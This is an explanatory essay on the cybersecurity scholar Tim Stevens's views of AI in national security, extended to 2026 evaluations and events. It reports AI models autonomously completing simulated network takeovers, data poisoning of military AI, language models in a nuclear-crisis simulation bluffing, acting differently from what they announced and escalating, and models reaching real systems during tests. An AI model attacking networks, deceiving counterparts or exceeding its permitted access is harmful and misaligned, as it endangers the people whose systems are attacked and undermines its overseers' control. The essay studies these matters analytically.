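# Tim Stevens on AI, national security and emerging technology

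## Who Tim Stevens is and how he treats claims about new technology

Tim Stevens is Professor of International Security in the Department of War Studies at King's College London. He writes about the politics of cybersecurity (the protection of computer systems and the societies that rely on them), and especially about what states do to one another through computer networks. He treats artificial intelligence (AI) as one of several technologies that governments, firms and criminals use for their own ends.

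Stevens came to the subject from outside engineering, with a first degree in archaeology from University College London, then two master's degrees and a doctorate in war studies from King's College London, according to his King's staff page, *Professor Tim Stevens*. His doctorate, completed in 2013, dealt with how elite ideas of time and history shape cybersecurity politics, according to *Dr Tim Stevens*, his page at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank where he is an Associate Fellow. His book *Cyber Security and the Politics of Time* takes up the same theme. He joined the war studies department at King's as a lecturer in 2016, and older sources list him as a senior lecturer in 2020 and a reader in 2022, both British ranks below professor. He has also led a project on "cyber statecraft" funded by the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, part of the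 Ministry of Defence, so he studies British security policy from fairly close by.

His recent books include *What is Cybersecurity For?* (2023), the *Research Handbook on Cyberwarfare* (2024) and *Cyber Risk* (2026). Little of his work concerns AI directly. His staff page does not list AI among his research interests, and none of the eleven recent publications there has AI in its title. His direct writing on AI consists mainly of a 2020 article, a 2021 interview and the slides from a 2025 keynote. Anyone describing his view of AI in national security has to infer part of it from his work on cybersecurity, and should make clear which part.

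What holds the work together is the conviction that cybersecurity is a branch of politics. He put this flatly in a podcast recorded after Russia's invasion of Ukraine: cybersecurity "is a political and strategic problem, not a technical one", in the words that King's College London's *How cyber operations, social media and artificial intelligence are changing warfare* (2022) quotes. The same page paraphrases him more mildly, as holding that the problem is not *only* a technical one, and the milder version fits his writing better, since he takes trouble over how the software works. His example was propaganda. A state that wants to convince a foreign population that its government cannot be trusted will use every platform it can reach, so the choice of platform explains little and the aim explains a good deal. (The podcast also contains some striking predictions about AI in war. Those are the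 work of his colleague Kenneth Payne.)

### How he handles a large claim

Stevens (2020), in *Knowledge in the grey zone*, remarks drily that people were proposing AI, "in tune with the zeitgeist", as a "solution" (his quotation marks) to every sort of cyber threat. The article is mainly about what automated detection does to security knowledge. The grey zone is hostile activity between states and other actors that stays below the threshold of armed conflict. Stevens deals with hype in the article by breaking "AI" into particular techniques and uses, examining the metaphors used to sell the products, and paying attention to who is making the claim. He does not present these habits as a method, but a reader can apply them elsewhere.

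Stevens uses "AI" as a placeholder for a set of machine-learning methods, in which a program adjusts itself to data instead of following hand-written rules. He expressly does not mean a new form of intelligence. By that definition, the security industry has used AI since at least the 1990s. His early example is the Bayesian spam filter, a useful tool that worries nobody. The filter counts how often each word occurs in messages that people have marked as spam and in messages they have kept. When a new message arrives, the filter combines the counts for its words into a probability that the message is spam, and blocks it if the probability is high enough.

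The other uses of AI in the article have little in common with the spam filter or with each other. Attackers use learning algorithms to produce malware (malicious software) that keeps changing its appearance, and to search for weaknesses in a target. Defenders once relied on matching files against a database of known malware. They now also use software that learns what is normal on a network and flags departures from it. Each use can succeed or fail for its own reasons, so "AI will fix cybersecurity" is too vague to be true or false until someone names the technique and the job. For example, a database of known malware is always out of date, which is a good reason to use some kind of learning system, but it doesn't follow that the system will also detect a dishonest employee.

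He was still sorting this way five years later. Stevens (2025), in *Is AI the Future of Cyber?*, a keynote to a NATO-linked association of reserve officers, divided "AI-enabled threats" into six kinds: cybercrime, vulnerability scanning, automated exploitation, malware innovation, data poisoning (corrupting the data from which a model learns) and the manipulation of autonomous systems. The slide has another heading below these, "AI-generated threats?", with nothing listed under it.

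The immune system is the metaphor that interests Stevens most in the 2020 article. Darktrace, a British security company, sold a product called the Enterprise Immune System, which the company said learned an organisation's "pattern of life" and so could "distinguish friend from foe". Stevens calls the power of such platforms to detect, root out and inoculate "putative". He adds that people have long likened cybersecurity to public health and epidemiology, citing *Analogical reasoning and cyber security* (2013), which he wrote with David Betz.

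The immune system analogy is a quick way to explain why a defence might learn from experience instead of consulting a list. But the members of an organisation often disagree about what its health consists of, whereas the cells of a body more or less share an interest in the body's survival, and the analogy passes over this difference without argument. Stevens notes that the anomalies these systems look for inside a firm include leakers and whistle-blowers. He does not connect this to the metaphor, but if the organisation is a body, then the whistle-blower is an infection, and a contestable judgement about loyalty becomes something like a medical fact. Stevens also notes that clients can adjust how much odd behaviour the software tolerates to suit their appetite for risk and their resources, a management decision that has no counterpart in an immune system.

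Stevens is less explicit about who benefits. He mostly attributes claims to the industry, writing that vendors "claim" and companies "promote", and he describes the immune-system products as a response to "market demand". His evidence for the demand is a 2019 survey by the consultancy Capgemini, in which 61% of enterprises reported that they could not detect network breaches without AI, and 69% believed they would need it to respond to them. He cites these figures as a sign that talk of an AI "arms race" between attackers and defenders had reached customers, not as evidence that AI catches intruders. The survey recorded what firms believed they needed and did not measure detection rates. The question of who benefits also applies to the survey, because Capgemini sells technology services, including security, and had an interest in the answer, but Stevens does not mention this.

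Stevens also doesn't reject a claim just because the person making it has a commercial motive. The vendors said their products freed analysts from trivial alerts for more important work, and he accepts this as "a legitimate comment" on conditions in security operations centres, where staff receive more reports than they can sift.

### Indispensable, which is not the same as a solution

Stevens takes AI seriously. In the 2020 article he calls it a "sine qua non for modern militaries", drawing on the defence analyst Larry Lewis, and says there are few grounds for assuming it is inferior to human intelligence. The keynote's headings went further. Under "Why AI is critical to the future of cybersecurity", he listed threat detection, automated repair, better decision-making and greater interoperability, among other things.

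These statements are consistent with the scare quotes around "solution". An army may need AI because its opponents have it, yet be no safer than it was before anyone had it. The keynote gives another reason for caution under a companion heading, "Why cybersecurity is critical to the future of AI". Military AI systems for reconnaissance, command and weapons are high-value targets. An attacker might poison the data or use a model's outputs to reconstruct its training data (model inversion), and Stevens lists compromised targeting and misinformed command among the military consequences. The more an army depends on such systems, the more an attacker can gain by targeting them.

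### The scepticism against the evidence of 2026

In 2020 Stevens wrote that the security industry was worried about the "future deployment" of offensive AI. Such AI is now in use, and the best public measurements of it come from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. In April 2026 the institute published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, about a model from the American company Anthropic. One test used "The Last Ones", a cyber range, or simulated network built for practice attacks. It has 32 steps from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and the institute estimated that a human would need 20 hours to complete it. The institute reported that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so, and averaged 22 steps. It failed on a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial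 site. The institute noted that the ranges had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms.

By May a newer version of the same model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also tracked the length of the tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and that spring's models then beat both trends. Some had reached the limit of what the test could measure, since its longest task takes an expert 12 hours.

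The hardest range so far, Zero Energy, followed on 1 December. It has stronger security controls than earlier ranges and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke through on every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra, succeeded 12 times out of 12, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. Thesis9's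 *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The 2020 article and the 2025 keynote both predate these tests, so comparing them extends Stevens's argument rather than reporting his response. Very little of his scepticism depends on AI being weak. His doubts about capability are mild and concern defensive products, which miss attacks and raise false alarms, and whose makers may oversell them. Tests of attacking models hardly bear on these doubts. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government account of trials on the defending side, gives the doubts some support by warning that a high benchmark score does not necessarily carry over to real use.

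Stevens's phrase "a set of machine-learning methods" is now more dated than his doubts. It was a good description of spam filters and network monitors, each built for one job. It is a poorer description of a single general-purpose model that scouts a network, plans a route through it and writes the tools it lacks. It is hard to break down a claim about such a model by technique, but one can still ask which network it was used on, what access it had, which defenders it faced and which safeguards were running. The institute's own caveats are about details of this kind.

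Asking who benefits also gives a mixed result here. When Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was dangerous enough to need a special programme to protect critical software, sceptics suspected it was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some noted OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. A company does gain from being thought to own a dangerous product, which is a reason to check its claims. The institute, which has no product to sell, checked this one and found the capability real. It later backed OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber risk.

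The remaining doubts are about what effects AI's capabilities will have. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that in September 2026, despite months of official warnings and a record rate of software patches, observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Models from four companies had reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. By late November, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, was seeing "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks, but it added that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC also says it thinks AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly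 likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

This is roughly what one would expect if, as Stevens holds, the aims come first and the tools serve them. It also fits a line he quotes from the RAND analyst Martin Libicki, that there is "no forced entry in cyberspace", because whoever gets in uses pathways that the system itself provides.

This is not much comfort, though. The absence of consequences in September ("not yet observed") was weak evidence about November, when there was "a marked rise", and November's evidence is weak about next year. Old weaknesses are also enough to do harm if it costs $50 to look for them. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months* (2026) that Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because attackers can now find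 and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a vast scale. Anyone who concludes that there is nothing to worry about because the techniques are not new is making a claim about security without arguing for it, which is what Stevens objects to in the sales literature.

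## How AI changes security knowledge and military decisions

Most of *Knowledge in the grey zone* is about how an organisation comes to believe somebody is attacking it. Stevens argues that machine learning changes who or what produces that belief, and on what grounds. He begins with ordinary network defence and ends with military targeting. The early steps of his argument are easier to support than the later ones.

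### From known threats to unusual behaviour

Stevens's argument starts with the growing number of networked devices. Each one generates records and gives attackers another possible way in, and security software reports more than people have the attention to read. The industry is also short of trained staff. He therefore calls automation "a reasonable technical fix" for some of these problems, and he does not retract this later.

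Signature-based detection, the older form of automation, matches files against a database of known malware. Stevens accepts that it still works against malware that has already been catalogued. It fails against malware that changes its appearance every few seconds, because the database can't already contain each new version. Poireault (2026), in *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*, has since reported an official forecast that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in ransomware attacks (which lock a victim's data and demand payment) on British critical infrastructure by 2028.

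Anomaly-based detection looks for departures from a baseline of normal activity, which the software keeps revising, so it can flag an attack without recognising it. Stevens's examples are an employee who is active at odd times of the night and a sudden spike in transfers of commercial data. The baseline therefore covers machines and also staff, customers and, in a government agency, the citizens who use its services. He notes an "uneasy tension" between designing networks that make users safer and watching every user as a possible threat.

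He also sees a change in the kind of reasoning. Signature matching is deductive, because it applies a known rule, that files with a certain pattern are malicious, to each file. Anomaly detection is closer to induction, because the patterns come from the data. In a 2021 interview, Science Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*, he described "a mode of calculation that puts data before hypotheses", but added that real systems usually do a bit of both. He does not think starting from data removes human assumptions. Programmers often choose the categories in advance, and a system that learns from skewed examples will reproduce the skew.

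Most unusual behaviour is harmless, but the software flags some of it anyway (false positives), and it also misses some attacks (false negatives). Analysts have to check each alert, so software that was supposed to reduce the amount of data they handle leaves them with a large volume of alerts. Stevens writes that the industry responded by adding another layer of AI to sort the alerts.

### What a false-alarm rate means in practice

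Stevens gives no figures for this problem, so the ones below are invented to illustrate it. Suppose a network records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are hostile. At a sensitive setting, the detector catches 99% of hostile events and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. At a stricter setting, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 99 | 90 |
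| Attacks missed | 1 | 10 |
| False alerts | 9,999 | about 1,000 |
| Share of alerts that are real | about 1% | about 8% |

A detector that catches 99% of attacks and has a 1% false-alarm rate still produces about 99 false alerts in every 100, because harmless events outnumber hostile ones by 9,999 to 1. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alert, the sensitive setting requires about 210 analysts working eight-hour shifts, compared with 23 for the strict one.

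The sensitive setting catches nine more attacks a day but produces about 9,000 more alerts, or roughly 1,000 for each extra attack. The choice of setting can't be made from these figures alone. A hospital whose patients could die in an outage might accept that many alerts, while a retailer might reasonably decide to lose some data instead. The results therefore depend heavily on the tolerance that a customer of these products chooses. It also matters who is harmed. If the events are employees' actions, many of the false alerts put an innocent person under suspicion, and that person is probably not the manager who chose the setting.

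The best setting also changes with the threat. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warns that progress in frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If hostile events in the example rose tenfold, to 1,000 a day, the strict setting would miss 100 of them, and moving to the sensitive one would add only about 100 alerts for each extra attack caught. An organisation could therefore have good reasons to loosen or tighten its detector even if its values and software stayed the same.

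### Usable information and true information

The most ambitious claim in the 2020 article is that AI-driven detection "risks sacrificing 'truth' for 'utility' and 'convenience'". Stevens credits much of the reasoning to two other scholars at King's. In *Governing others*, Aradau and Blanke (2017) studied how intelligence and security agencies look for anomalies, using the documents that Edward Snowden leaked, declassified material and the British government's case for bulk surveillance powers. They argue that these agencies no longer identify a dangerous "other" only as an enemy or a deviant. An algorithm now produces the other as an anomaly, which can be a "dot" (roughly, a data point far from the rest), a "spike" (a sudden jump over time) or a "node" (a telling position in a network of contacts).

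Stevens draws several conclusions from this work. Agencies adopted such analysis because they had too much data and needed something to act on, so they judge the output more by whether it is "actionable" than by whether it is true. Normality in this analysis means only that data points resemble one another. Leaving out categories such as nationality may make a system look free of prejudice, but it also makes it hard for critics to show that the dots and spikes fall mostly on one group of people. The system also recalculates similarity all the time, often in ways that even its analysts cannot see, so people have no stable rule to challenge, whereas a person on a written watch list can at least dispute the criteria for being on it.

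The claim about truth needs some qualification when it is extended from counter-terrorism to network defence. A false alert is of little use, and a security team can often check an alert by examining the machine for malware. An analyst who suspects a person of planning violence has no comparable test. Aradau and Blanke's argument therefore applies best to the parts of cybersecurity that concern people, such as the search for disloyal staff. Stevens uses their reasoning to extend the claim to network defence, but gives no example of a security team that preferred a convenient answer to a correct one.

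Stevens does not mention it, but the way organisations measure security work would support his argument. An organisation can count the alerts its staff have closed and the minutes they took, but not the attacks that nobody noticed, so it can use only the first two to judge the work. In the example above, a manager using the strict setting would see far fewer false alarms and a much shorter queue, but would have no record of the ten attacks that got through.

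By 2021 he had softened the claim. He told Science Media Hub that a learning system that nobody supervises has no way to test its findings against justice, ethics or "even in many cases, common sense". But he called this an extreme case and said that in most cybersecurity systems people set and adjust the parameters. He saw the task as combining the strengths of people and machines so that efficiency did not become the only thing that counted.

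Stevens acknowledges that people are biased. The 2020 article lists what sways analysts who produce cyber threat intelligence (processed information about attackers, made to support decisions), including groupthink, media reports, deference to experts, and their own beliefs and prejudices. He concludes that responsible intelligence work cannot be left to machines alone. That is an odd conclusion to draw from a list of human failings. It makes more sense if the machines learn from material that the same analysts selected and labelled, because automation would then hide their biases without removing them.

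### Who decides when machines supply the options

Armed forces use the term "human-machine teaming" for the sharing of tasks between people and automated systems. Stevens quotes a 2018 Ministry of Defence paper that proposed integrating people, AI and robotics into "warfighting systems" to outperform opponents. American writers speak of "centaur warfighters", which combine the machine's precision with the person's flexibility.

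Debates about autonomous weapons usually concern whether a person is in the loop (the system cannot act until someone approves), on the loop (someone watches and can intervene) or out of it. Stevens, citing Jutta Weber and Lucy Suchman, asks whether we are in the loop at all "if our choices are between paths of action relayed by machines". With the detector at its strict setting, for example, analysts are formally in the loop because they rule on every one of about 1,090 alerts, but they never see the other 998,910 events. Similarly, an officer choosing among three targets recommended by software can refuse them all but is unlikely to hear of any target the software left out.

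Human staffs have always narrowed commanders' options too, and people still regard generals as making the decisions. Stevens's concern is that the workings of AI are "frequently unknowable". A commander can ask a staff officer why a plan was dropped and judge the answer, but cannot do this with many learning systems.

This makes his 2021 view look surprisingly relaxed. He was "relatively confident" that AI was being used "to inform rather than determine" strategic decisions about cybersecurity, such as publicly naming an attacker or choosing a response. He said those decisions belonged to people with the legal and constitutional authority to make them, "and rightly so". His answer addresses who makes the final decision, whereas the 2020 question was about how much is left to decide by that point. Both views can be right, because an official may keep all the authority while most of the influence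 passes to the people or systems that prepared the options.

British policy is now divided between automating cyber defence and keeping humans in charge of it. Computer Weekly reported in July 2026 that the NCSC envisaged AI agents that would find weaknesses and defend against them "without necessarily needing human intervention". Two months later Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why that is hard. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) opens with a maxim from the researcher Halvar Flake, that offensive problems are technical and "all defensive problems are political problems", which is close to Stevens's own view. Chismon argued that an attacker's software gets a clear signal when it succeeds but defensive software does not, and that a bad patch or firewall rule can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. According to Martin,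 he concluded that a human has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

Chismon suggested that organisations start with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarise threat intelligence for human analysts. Stevens's argument implies that these summaries deserve more suspicion than they would get under the framework Chismon's agency uses to judge automation, which covers reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Summaries look harmless by those criteria because they change nothing on the network, but they determine what the analyst knows, and an analyst cannot correct for the omission of a report they never see.

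Stevens thought in 2021 that biased AI was a bigger problem for "warfighting and battlespace management" than for cybersecurity, because the stakes are generally higher. The chance of an error may be the same in both, but in cybersecurity an administrator can restore a wrongly blocked account. He said that letting the data "speak for themselves" might be an interesting approach to analytics but was not a sound basis for strategic action.

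An opponent can also introduce errors on purpose. The 2025 keynote listed several dangers when military AI is itself the target, including "loss of strategic surprise", compromised targeting and misinformed command. The last two are attacks on knowledge of the kind that the 2020 article describes. If officers choose among options that a model supplies, an enemy who corrupts the model can influence the choice without deceiving any officer directly. The model's opacity helps the attacker, because staff who cannot follow its calculations in normal times will struggle to notice tampering.

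### "People reason, machines calculate"

In the interview, Stevens justified keeping people in charge partly by saying that "people reason, machines calculate". He said people brought intuition and reason to major decisions "in a way that machines currently cannot". He was wise to include "currently", because "calculation" does not adequately describe the hypotheses and experiments AI models used to break into the Zero Energy range in 2026.

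Stevens's colleague Kenneth Payne ran a more direct test. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described only in words.

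The models bluffed and reasoned about one another's reputations. At low stakes Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but it usually went further than announced once a crisis turned nuclear. GPT-5.2 showed restraint in games without a deadline and lost all of them, but won 75% of the games with one. In one game with a deadline, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of failing to follow through and predicted a conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 launched a nuclear one. Anomaly detection has a similar weakness, because a baseline drawn from past behaviour is a poor guide to an opponent who has a reason to change.

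This is hard to reconcile with a sharp contrast between reasoning and calculating, though the models are no longer the newest. It is weaker evidence about how they reached their decisions, because the experiment required them to write reflections and self-assessments, and a written rationale can accompany a choice without causing it. Payne's design was partly meant to examine that possibility. All the players were models, so the games offer no direct comparison with people.

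Stevens also said in the same interview that "software doesn't think like people," which holds up much better. Payne's game offered eight concessions, from a minimal gesture to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing badly. Both sides made nuclear threats or displays in 95% of the games. Payne also cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues, in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. An adviser that reasons fluently and never recommends backing down may be more dangerous than one that merely calculates, because its advice is easier to accept.

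Stevens also said that "strategy will remain an art, not a science", though he allowed that machines might come to assist in important ways. Payne's results do little to confirm or refute this view. The models bluffed and managed their reputations, which are both part of the art. But GPT-5.2 behaved so differently with and without a deadline that a government could not have judged from one setting how far to trust it in the other.

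### Who answers for escalation

In the interview Stevens also based the case for human authority on responsibility, which does not depend on machines being worse at thinking. He was discussing persistent engagement, the American doctrine of staying in continuous contact with adversaries in cyberspace instead of waiting to respond. He expected software to respond to threats "within set bounds" as well as flag them, so his confidence that people were in charge applied to strategy and not to every tactical move. He wanted to establish "what constitutes a decision and who is responsible for it". A state that escalated by accident could not answer the aggrieved party by blaming a machine. He took some comfort from states' general reluctance to escalate skirmishes on networks.

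Payne's simulation shows why blaming the software would fail. The program occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident or an unauthorised act, and only the side whose action was changed knew. GPT-5.2 once ordered nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets", and the program turned them into all-out nuclear war. In such a case, the other side sees only the attack. It would not have time to check a message blaming the software, and a deliberate attacker would send the same message.

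In a milder case outside simulations, AI models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, Martin reported. These were companies' models under test, not weapons, so the incidents are little evidence of how armed forces would behave. But they do show that who is responsible for software that ends up in somebody else's system is no longer a hypothetical question. It was easier to answer here because the companies were known. A victim in the grey zone would first have to work out whose software it was, and the state responsible might deny it.

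Stevens closes the 2020 article with the historian Lewis Mumford's warning against starting any automatic process that one cannot stop. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* (2026) reports similar advice from the NCSC, which urged organisations to limit their agents' autonomy and keep them under human oversight. A shutdown control is worth having, but it cannot undo an action the system has already taken. It may also be harder to use than it seems, because organisations automated detection to handle data that their staff could not read and still cannot. A team that switches the system off during an attack therefore loses most of its view of the network when it needs it most.

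## Speed, anticipation and the pace of policy

An emergency stop is useful only if somebody can reach it in time, and software can do a lot of harm before anyone reads the alert. One remedy is to make people and institutions faster. Stevens is wary of the appeal of speed in *Cyber Security and the Politics of Time* (2016), the book that grew out of his doctorate, and he argues against it directly in a short essay of the same title for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. Neither work deals with the AI systems of 2026, so applying them to this year's events extends his argument.

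### Three clocks

In the CREST essay, Stevens sympathises with policymakers who feel they are always catching up with new malware, cybercrime and foreign spies, but he thinks the feeling misleads them because different actors work on different timescales. Computers act in fractions of a second, so people delegate split-second responses to them. Security specialists also have to decide quickly, but he wants them to focus on "shaping the rules by which these technological systems act" and stay out of the machines' "millisecond decision-loops". Democratic policymaking is slower still, since institutions have to deliberate and negotiate. Stevens gives no units for the two slower timescales, but minutes or hours for specialists and months or years for policy are reasonable guesses.

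Stevens advises against trying to work at somebody else's pace. After a cyberattack that damages infrastructure and hurts people, responders should react fast, while legislators should take the time to write policy that "addresses the future, not over-reacts to the past". He regards some delay between an event and the political response as a resource because it gives people time to think.

The essay's evidence for this is thin. Stevens writes that there is "no evidence policy made in haste is any better" than slower policy, and adds that the opposite is true. His reason is that the issues are important enough to deserve longer thought, which justifies taking care but does not show that slow policies have turned out better. He also wants governments to cut "bureaucratic torpor", without explaining how anyone could tell torpor from deliberation while it is going on. He pays more attention to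 slowness in the book, where the third chapter gives deceleration, including inertia and lag, about as many pages as acceleration.

### An imagined attack on a hospital

Suppose someone logs in to a hospital's network at 2 a.m. with a nurse's stolen password and starts encrypting files. Within a second, the hospital's security software detects that the account is rewriting hundreds of files and disconnects that computer from the network. Nobody has to approve this at the time, because the security team wrote the rule months earlier, after asking the wards which machines could safely be disconnected. The software may isolate an office computer by itself, but if an intensive-care monitor behaves oddly, it may only raise an alarm.

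At 2.20 the alert reaches the engineer on call, who finds that the attacker has also got into the server holding patient records. Disconnecting the server would protect the records but force every ward to work on paper. The engineer rings the duty doctor, learns that a surgeon is halfway through an operation, waits while a nurse prints that patient's notes, and disconnects the server at 2.50. Deciding when to disconnect it takes local knowledge that the software lacks, and no minister could have helped.

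Over the following year, the health ministry works out whether hospitals must keep medical devices on a separate network, and who should pay to replace scanners that their makers no longer support. A rule issued the next morning would probably have been about nurses' passwords.

The software acted alone at 2.14, but it applied a judgement that people had made earlier, with time to think, which is roughly what Stevens recommends. The example also shows a gap in his scheme. He wants specialists to write the rules, but a rule about which machines may be taken offline is partly a decision about whose safety comes first, and somebody has to answer for it, as with automated retaliation between states. Political decisions are slow, so this one has to reach the specialists before an attack begins.

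Health software shows how short that time can be. OpenEMR is a free medical records system used by an estimated 100,000 providers. In *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, Baines (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck published a large batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November and put vulnerable decoy copies online in seven countries. The first attacks came the next day. Over 23 days the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from only 12 internet addresses. By 4 December none of the flaws had appeared in the American government's catalogue of flaws under attack, so a clinic relying on that catalogue would still have had no warning. VulnCheck sells such early warnings and benefits from the story. It also chose the publication date, so the race between attackers and defenders began with a human decision.

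### How a possible future governs the present

The book is more about how people imagine the future than how fast they work. Stevens calls security "an exercise in futurity", a constant effort to reduce uncertainty about the future. Nobody can observe an attack that has not happened, so anyone who wants action now has to make the attack vivid.

Some people anticipate threats through what scholars call "cyber doom" scenarios, in which an adversary exploits software flaws to bring energy, finance and transport to a halt. They invoke Pearl Harbor, Hurricane Katrina and 9/11, although the scenarios bear little resemblance to how those events unfolded. Stevens calls such arguments "unhelpful at best, and cynical and counterproductive at worst", but he thinks governments are right to be concerned about what insecure networks could do.

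Another way is to rehearse the attack. Stevens discusses exercises including Eligible Receiver, in which American government hackers played North Korean attackers in 1997, and Cyber ShockWave, a 2010 simulation by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. In Cyber ShockWave, former officials acted out a national crisis, which CNN broadcast as *We Were Warned*. The title's past tense makes viewers look back on a disaster that has not happened and on the people who failed to prevent it. Stevens borrows the media scholar Richard Grusin's word "premediation" for this practice of experiencing events through the media before they happen. The weaknesses an exercise reveals and the alarm people remember from it both become reasons to spend money or recruit staff now.

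The Eligible Receiver exercise found real weaknesses, but it is much poorer evidence about whether an enemy will exploit them, since the organisers decided what the enemy would do. The argument from catastrophe is also hard to refute, because if the attack never comes, officials can credit their preparations or say that it is still coming.

The anomaly detectors in Stevens's 2020 article take anticipation further than the exercises in the book, because they search continuously for threats that nobody has identified yet. When a security team questions an employee about a late-night login, it is acting on present conduct because of a possible future offence. E-IR's *Catastrophic Futures, Precarious Presents & Temporal Politics of (In)security* finds the same reasoning at the centre of the Western response to terrorism after 2001.

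One advantage of official warnings in 2026 over the doom scenarios is that people can check them. In a May 2025 assessment of the threat up to 2027, the NCSC used a fixed scale of probability terms and judged that AI would almost certainly make intrusions more effective, and so more frequent and intense. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports a newer forecast that China, Russia and other states are highly likely to use AI routinely in cyber operations by 2028. Readers will be able to tell in 2028 whether the agency was wrong, which nobody could do with an undated "cyber Pearl Harbor". The older style of warning survives in places. The review describes a December 2025 attack on Poland's energy grid, which Britain and the EU blamed on Russian intelligence, partly in terms of the 500,000 people who could have lost power had it worked.

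### What the security is for

Stevens's positive proposal is independent of this critique. In the CREST essay he asks societies to decide what cybersecurity is for in the short to medium term, and then what sort of connected world it should protect in the long term. He thinks governments listen too much to security agencies and big business and too little to citizens, and he wants the public good to guide spending and professional conduct. One of his long-term questions is whether surveillance has to come first, or whether security could help people pursue their own legitimate aims.

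In the hospital, this would mean asking patients whether they would accept some risk to their records in exchange for less monitoring of the staff who treat them. The proposal assumes that there is time to ask. Stevens does not say who would ask the question or how a government would act on a divided answer, though a two-page essay has little room to explain this.

### The case for hurrying in 2026

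That assumption now looks much less safe. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," it said in a statement that Martin quotes. The warning closely resembles the "tomorrow is too late" story that Stevens tells policymakers to resist, but the agencies had figures to support it.

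Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck's count of software flaws catalogued in 2026 reached 100,222 on 13 November. Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the surge to AI-assisted searching. The pace also seems to have increased during the year. The Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, shows 57,883 flaws published in the first eight months, or about 7,200 a month. Reaching the mid-November totals from there would require around 16,000 a month, though the trackers may count slightly differently.

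Once a flaw is published, attackers know where to look. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline figure from the security company Rapid7's third-quarter report. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, the NCSC told organisations to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). Dave Chismon of the NCSC had already argued in September that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can.

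However, attackers have used few of the new flaws. VulnCheck puts the share exploited at a steady rate of about 1.4%, as Cornelißen also reports. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) quotes a VulnCheck researcher who said in July that AI was so far helping people who look for flaws more than those who exploit them. In September observers had seen no rise in attacks to match the record patching, and on 3 November Martin reported no matching rise in exploitation.

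A steady share is only partly reassuring, because the number of exploited flaws can still rise. If 1.4% held in both years, attackers exploited about 670 of the flaws catalogued in 2025 and about 1,400 of those catalogued so far in 2026. The share is also a doubtful measure. The Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because more organisations can now issue catalogue numbers, so the published total would have grown even without AI.

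Then, on 24 November, the NCSC reported its "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The steady 1.4% is consistent with this because it covers only catalogued software flaws. Martin relates one of the agency's examples, a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that an AI agent can find in minutes. Such a key has no catalogue number, so the 1.4% figure would not include it. The agency added that the new attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, at least until somebody designs them for stealth.

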